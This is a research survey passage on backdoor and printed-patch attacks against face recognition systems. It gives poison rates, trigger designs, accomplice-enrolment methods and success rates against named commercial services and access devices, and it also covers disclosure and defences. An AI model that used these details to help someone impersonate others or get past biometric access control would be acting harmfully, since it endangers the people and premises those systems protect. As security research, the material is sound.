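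In practice, unintended objects and unintended people also made the network give the target's name, which Dao and colleagues call a key limitation of the attack. Wenger and colleagues had already seen unintended objects do this with their 26 accessories, but there were no unintended wearers in their study, because their backdoor was meant to work for anyone. If Ines puts on the sunglasses and the network identifies her as Dana, the result counts as a success in Wenger and colleagues' study but as a false activation in Dao and colleagues' study. The two studies' success rates therefore measure different things, and we can't tell from a high rate for one chosen wearer what happens when someone else wears the glasses.

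Such leaks are to be expected if the poison teaches the network to associate the object, as well as the face, with the target. Sunglasses hide other people's eyes too, and if the network scores someone's own name only slightly above the target's, a little more evidence may be enough to change the result. To reduce the leaks, Dao and colleagues added penalty terms when computing the poison, which make the network less sensitive to the object on other people. The attacker presumably needs photographs of those people wearing it. Because the penalties only address other wearers, they may do little to stop other hats and glasses from triggering the backdoor.

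A backdoor that really worked for only one person would be much harder for an auditor to find. Photographing several employees in many accessories would reveal nothing unless the intended wearer was among them. Raj and colleagues' search would probably work poorly too, because it looks for an accessory that works on most faces. Counting files wouldn't help either, since the attacker alters photographs already in the target's folder. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* reports that most of 15 defences did poorly against the attack. Two that filter the training data removed some of the poison, but often discarded many clean photographs too, and one that repairs the finished model worked well.

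## Impersonation and evasion in systems that match a face to enrolled photographs

The volunteer studies all tested classifiers, but many systems in use compare faces with enrolled photographs. The attacks on these systems that work with an object mostly need an accomplice who enrols while wearing or holding it. They also aim at impersonation, so there is very little evidence on how well a worn trigger hides its wearer.

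### A threshold instead of a list of names

In a classifier, a trigger only has to make the target's name score highest. A system that compares embeddings also requires the similarity to exceed a threshold. Suppose the invented office switches to such a system, with a threshold of 0.35. When Ines wears the green glasses, her embedding has a similarity of 0.30 with that of Dana's enrolled photograph and 0.25 with that of her own. Dana is the closest match, but 0.30 is below the threshold, so the door stays shut.

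The label on the poisoned photographs is also a problem for the attacker. It ties the glasses to someone in the training data, but the finished system no longer uses the layer that produced those names. If that person isn't enrolled at the office, looking like them to the network won't get the wearer in.

Voth and colleagues planted ordinary classifier backdoors, with both physical and digital triggers, and then used the networks to compare people outside the training set. The backdoors worked poorly in this harder task. The networks also made so many mistakes on ordinary faces that an owner would be unlikely to use them. Voth and colleagues therefore designed a new training loss for the attacker. Dane (2023), a co-author, describes it in a bachelor's thesis as having two parts, one that preserves normal behaviour without the trigger and one that produces the malicious behaviour with it.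 To use it, an attacker must control the training code, which requires far more access than adding photographs to a folder.

### The master key

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) tried to make one person match any enrolled user, including people who enrolled after the attack. The trigger was the impersonator's own face, so they didn't test glasses, tape or any other worn object.

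Guo and colleagues used a Siamese network, which passes two photographs through identical layers and computes the differences between the resulting features. Further layers turn these differences into a probability that the photographs show the same person. Training uses pairs labelled "same" or "different". In 1 to 3% of the pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same". The training set had more than 20 million pairs, so even 1% is over 200,000 altered pairs, all made from ten pictures of the attacker. They assumed that the attacker controls the whole training process.

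Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They took three new photographs of each attacker, with different cameras, lighting and poses, and compared them with 5,749 people who were not in the training data.

| Poisoned pairs | Success with one photograph | Success in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
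| 3% | 85–98% | 99% |

The researchers' faces matched few people in the clean model, so the backdoor training must have caused the rest of the matches. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 94.5% to between 93.1% and 94.4%. But 94.5% is low for current face recognition, and a stricter system might have been harder to attack.

When Le Roux and colleagues tried to build a similar master key into networks that compare faces by cosine similarity, with a pattern added to the face as the trigger, no attempt exceeded 15.2%. Geometry helps to explain the difference. Suppose the embeddings *u₁*, *u₂* and so on of the enrolled people all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, as they roughly do if the network separates people well. For any embedding *v* of length 1,

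$$\sum_i (v\cdot u_i)^2\le 1$$

Each match at a threshold *δ* uses up at least *δ*² of this total, so *v* can match at most 1/*δ*² people. With a threshold of 0.35, that is eight people, however many have enrolled. Real embeddings aren't exactly at right angles, so the limit is only approximate. It is consistent with Le Roux and colleagues' finding that the attack worked best on the networks that had trained least well. The limit doesn't apply to Guo and colleagues' network because its last layers learn when to output "same" instead of following a fixed formula.

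In *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply physical triggers to FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network. They note that few backdoor studies have looked at Siamese models.

### An accomplice enrols with the trigger

An attacker can avoid the limit on matches by not trying to match everyone. Le Roux and colleagues trained networks to map every face with the trigger to one small region of the embedding space. An accomplice with permission to enter the building then enrols while wearing the trigger, so the system stores an embedding in that region. Anyone who later wears the trigger gets a nearby embedding, and the system accepts them as the accomplice.

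Le Roux and colleagues showed that this attack requires only poisoned photographs, with no change to the training loss. They pasted a trigger onto 5% of the training images and labeled them all as one person. On all five network designs, images of two different people then matched at or close to 100% of the time when both carried the trigger, while ordinary recognition stayed about as good as before.

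They also lowered the poison rate on one design. The attack still succeeded on more than 99% of pairs at a rate of 0.05%, but on at most 4.2% at 0.01%. The training collection has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, according to Wang and colleagues, so these rates come to about 2,900 and 580 poisoned images. The number of poisoned images doesn't explain the failure at the lower rate, since 36 to 143 were enough in the classifier experiments. Their share of the images under the target's name doesn't explain it either. An average person in the collection has 68 images, so 580 poisoned ones would make up about 90% of the target's total.

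Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the network forgets the trigger between poisoned images. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, roughly every second training batch of 1,024 contained one. At 0.01%, only one batch in ten did. This explanation is a guess, but it's a reason not to apply the rough figure for classifiers, 50 to 150 poisoned photographs, to large embedding networks.

### A printed patch and an untouched network

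An attack can work by tampering with enrolment alone, without touching training. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, an accomplice enrols while wearing a printed patch over part of the face, and other people wearing the same patch then pass as the accomplice. The researchers call this a backdoor, although only the stored photograph is compromised and the model is unaltered. The patch carries a computed pattern, like the printed eyeglass frames of 2016.

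To see which parts of the face matter, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of photographs of different celebrities and covered the same region in both. Covering the eyes and nose made the network rate the pairs as much more similar, because it relies heavily on those features to tell people apart. Covering the mouth or cheeks had little effect.

A patch both removes these differences and adds something that all its wearers share. In a simplified picture, an embedding has a personal part of length *a*, at right angles to everyone else's, and a shared part of length *b* that comes from the patch. The similarity between two different wearers is then

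$$S=\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

Suppose that for bare faces *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so that two strangers have a similarity of 0. If the patch halves *a* and raises *b* to 1, the similarity rises to 0.8, far above a threshold of 0.35. This happens because the network has little besides the patch to compare, even though it hasn't learned anything about the patch.

#### Digital tests on six models

The researchers first pasted patches onto photographs from four collections and tested six networks at a threshold of 0.35. The attack always succeeded on the network they used to compute the patches. On the other five, it succeeded on 92 to 100% of photographs with patches made from high-quality celebrity pictures, and on as few as 52% with patches made from other collections. Without a patch, faces of different people matched at most 1.5% of the time.

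The attack succeeded far more often when the accomplice enrolled wearing a patch. In the most extreme case, it succeeded on 97.8% of photographs when both the accomplice and the attacker wore a patch, but on 0.2% in a comparison attack where the accomplice enrolled with a bare face and only the attacker wore one.

The figures for bare faces don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the face. Separating the two would require figures for both people wearing a plain patch of the same shape.

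#### Commercial services and devices

In the physical tests on commercial services, five volunteers played accomplices and five others played attackers, making 25 pairs. The accomplice's stored picture was either an edited photograph or a camera photograph of them wearing the printed patch. The attackers always wore a real patch. The table compares these results with a fully digital test on 500 edited photographs.

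| Service | Fully digital | Edited picture enrolled, patch worn later | Patch worn both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The service mattered much more than whether the accomplice enrolled with an edited or a real photograph. Alibaba's results show that the physical score can be much lower even when the digital score is nearly perfect. Because the 25 pairs involve only ten people, one badly fitting patch could affect five results.

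The success of the attack also depends on the match threshold. With the patch worn both times, the average similarity on Huawei's service was 0.91, just below the required 0.93, so a slightly lower threshold might have let many more attackers through. The researchers tested specific versions of each service, one dated 2019, so the ranking may no longer hold.

They also varied the light, and the success rate stayed above 95%. When they turned the camera up to 20 degrees to either side, it stayed above 85%. But they ran both tests only on ArcSoft, one of the two services easiest to fool, so the results are weak evidence about the stricter ones.

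Finally, they tried three access devices, from SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian, all of which check whether a face is live. Attackers could adjust the patch and try up to three times. One device accepted all 25 attempts and another accepted five. For the third, the researchers report both 42% and "13/25", which is 52%.

When attackers wore an ordinary face mask as well as the patch, all three devices accepted them every time. This fits the simplified picture, because a face mask hides even more of the personal part. A face mask may also cause false matches by itself, which the researchers warn vendors about. Trials with face masks but no patches would show how much the patch contributed.

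### From one network to the whole system

A trigger that works on the recognition network must first get through face detection, alignment and the liveness check. Le Roux and colleagues measured these steps in 20 combinations of networks. They added the triggers to whole photographs before face detection and multiplied three rates:

$$\text{survival}=\text{face found}\times\text{accepted as live}\times\text{two people matched}$$

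The table gives some of the results for one combination. All the triggers are digital.

| Trigger | Network with the backdoor | Face found | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random square | Recognition | 99% | 21% | 98% | 20% |
| Computed face patch | Recognition | 99% | 20% | 98% | 20% |
| Computed face patch | None | 98% | 25% | 97% | 24% |
| Small random square | Liveness check | 99% | 43% | 3% | 1% |
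| Solid glasses | Liveness check | 97% | 87% | 63% | 53% |

In the first three rows, the recognition network alone would give a success rate of 97 or 98%. The liveness check cut this to 20 to 24%, even though it is meant to stop printed photos, not objects on real faces. The formula counts the liveness check only once. If the accomplice's enrolment photograph must also pass, at about 20% each time, the chance that both photographs pass and match falls to around 4%. The accomplice can presumably retry enrolment, though, so 20% is a better estimate for each attempt at the door.

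The second and third rows compare the backdoored model with a clean one, a comparison that many studies lack. Training a backdoor for the face patch raised the matching rate only from 97% to 98%, so the backdoor was almost unnecessary for this trigger.

Le Roux and colleagues took the picture of glasses from the 2017 study and fitted it over the eyes in face photographs. A recognition network without a backdoor matched 63% of the pairs of different people who had the same glasses pasted on, compared with 3% for the small square. Shared glasses can therefore make strangers match even if nobody has trained the network to respond to them. Real glasses would probably do so less often, because they don't look the same in every photograph.

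Alignment can also make a trigger fail. One computed pattern got every fake face past a backdoored liveness check when the check was tested alone, but only 7% when face detection and alignment ran first. A backdoor in the face detector can instead make alignment help the attack, by tilting the crop. Clean recognition networks matched many of these badly aligned faces with one another, and the best such attack had a survival rate of 93%.

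In their main physical test of a backdoored recognition network, Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note held in the hand as the trigger. They photographed ten people nine times over two days and ran the pictures through a full system. About 70% of pairs showing different people holding the note passed every stage when both photographs were taken on the same day, compared with 100% in the digital test of the recognition network alone. Only about 20% passed when the photographs were taken on different days. The 20% figure is more useful for judging the threat, since an accomplice would normally enrol on one day and the attacker would arrive on another. The attack failed when a hand hid two or more sides of the note, or when someone had drawn on it.

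Work from later in 2026 adds little on this point. *FIDA* plants backdoors in networks that produce face embeddings, but tests them on predicting race, emotion and age. It also simulates blur, compression and noise instead of using a camera.

### Disclosure and defences

The researchers reported the printed-patch attack to the affected vendors and suggested defences. They recommend checking picture quality at enrolment, testing that the face is live and looking for patches. For everyday use, they suggest a second factor such as a PIN, alerts for unusual attempts, and a prompt to take off face masks. The enrolment checks seem especially worthwhile, because the attack fails if the accomplice can't store a covered face. A guard watching people enrol would notice a printed patch over the eyes, but most of the people the researchers surveyed said nobody usually supervised enrolment.

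The researchers also tried to make a network more resistant by repeatedly computing small changes that made different faces look alike and training the network to tell those faces apart. Similarity between patch wearers fell at first, but so did accuracy on ordinary faces, which collapsed with further training. They found no setting that gave both good accuracy and good protection.

Poisoned training data may be easier to defend against. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that networks learn a poisoned identity faster than a genuine one, because a trigger is simpler than a face. Their defence removes the ten identities that the network learns fastest, one every 500 batches. This stopped the backdoor on all five designs by batch 3,000. The finished networks worked about as well as clean ones, even though the defence also removed some innocent people's photographs. Le Roux and colleagues also advise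 using many identities and limiting the number of images for each. None of these measures would help against the printed patch, which needs no poisoned training data.

### Does the object also hide the wearer?

If a system returns a single name, a trigger hides its wearer at least as often as the attack succeeds. Wenger and colleagues' bandana, for example, must have hidden nearly every wearer other than the target.

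A watchlist that reports every match above a threshold is different. In the simplified picture of the printed patch, a wearer has a similarity of 0.8 with the accomplice. Their similarity with their own bare photograph is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25+1}}\approx 0.45$$

At a threshold of 0.35, the system would report both people, so the wearer would have impersonated the accomplice without evading recognition. If the patch hid more of the face and reduced *a* to 0.3, the second similarity would fall to 0.29 and the system would report only the accomplice.

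Evasion without impersonation needs no backdoor. Wang and colleagues found 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 on physical attacks against face recognition, in which objects such as specially designed glasses, hats and stickers fool models that nobody has tampered with. Systems also fail to recognise people by accident. In the survey for *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, 59 of 73 people who had used face recognition said that it had at some point failed to recognise them, and 35 said that it had mistaken them for someone else. These answers cover every past use, so they can't give a failure rate per attempt.

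A worn object can also stop a clean model from recognising someone, so a test of evasion has to subtract the clean model's failure rate. Suppose a backdoored model fails to recognise 95% of people in sunglasses. If a clean model fails on 5% of the same photographs, the backdoor accounts for 90 percentage points. If the clean model fails on 80%, the backdoor accounts for only 15, and a person wearing sunglasses would usually go unrecognised without it.

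No published experiment appears to have compared impersonation with evasion using a worn object as a backdoor trigger in face recognition. The closest result, which involves no worn object, is in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023). Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir edited the last layer of a trained face recognition network so that it would no longer recognise one chosen person. They did this separately for ten celebrities, and the network then failed to match two photographs of the chosen celebrity 97 to 98% of the time. Accuracy on other people barely changed. The attacker has to replace the network, but the chosen person doesn't have to wear anything on their face. Zehavi and colleagues point out that the attack therefore also works where officials make people remove glasses and other accessories, as at a border.

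*BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier studies of evasion outside face recognition, in which a particular T-shirt was the trigger and made a detector fail to detect its wearer. This is a different task because the detector only has to find people, not tell them apart.

Le Roux and colleagues' backdoored networks would be a good place to start measuring evasion. If no accomplice has enrolled, a wearer's embedding may not be close to that of any enrolled photograph, and the system would return no name. This depends on how similar the embedding remains to that of the wearer's own photograph without the object, which the published matching rates don't measure. Even an unnamed wearer could be followed, because the network gives all wearers similar embeddings, and a system that links sightings from different cameras could connect one appearance of the object with the next.
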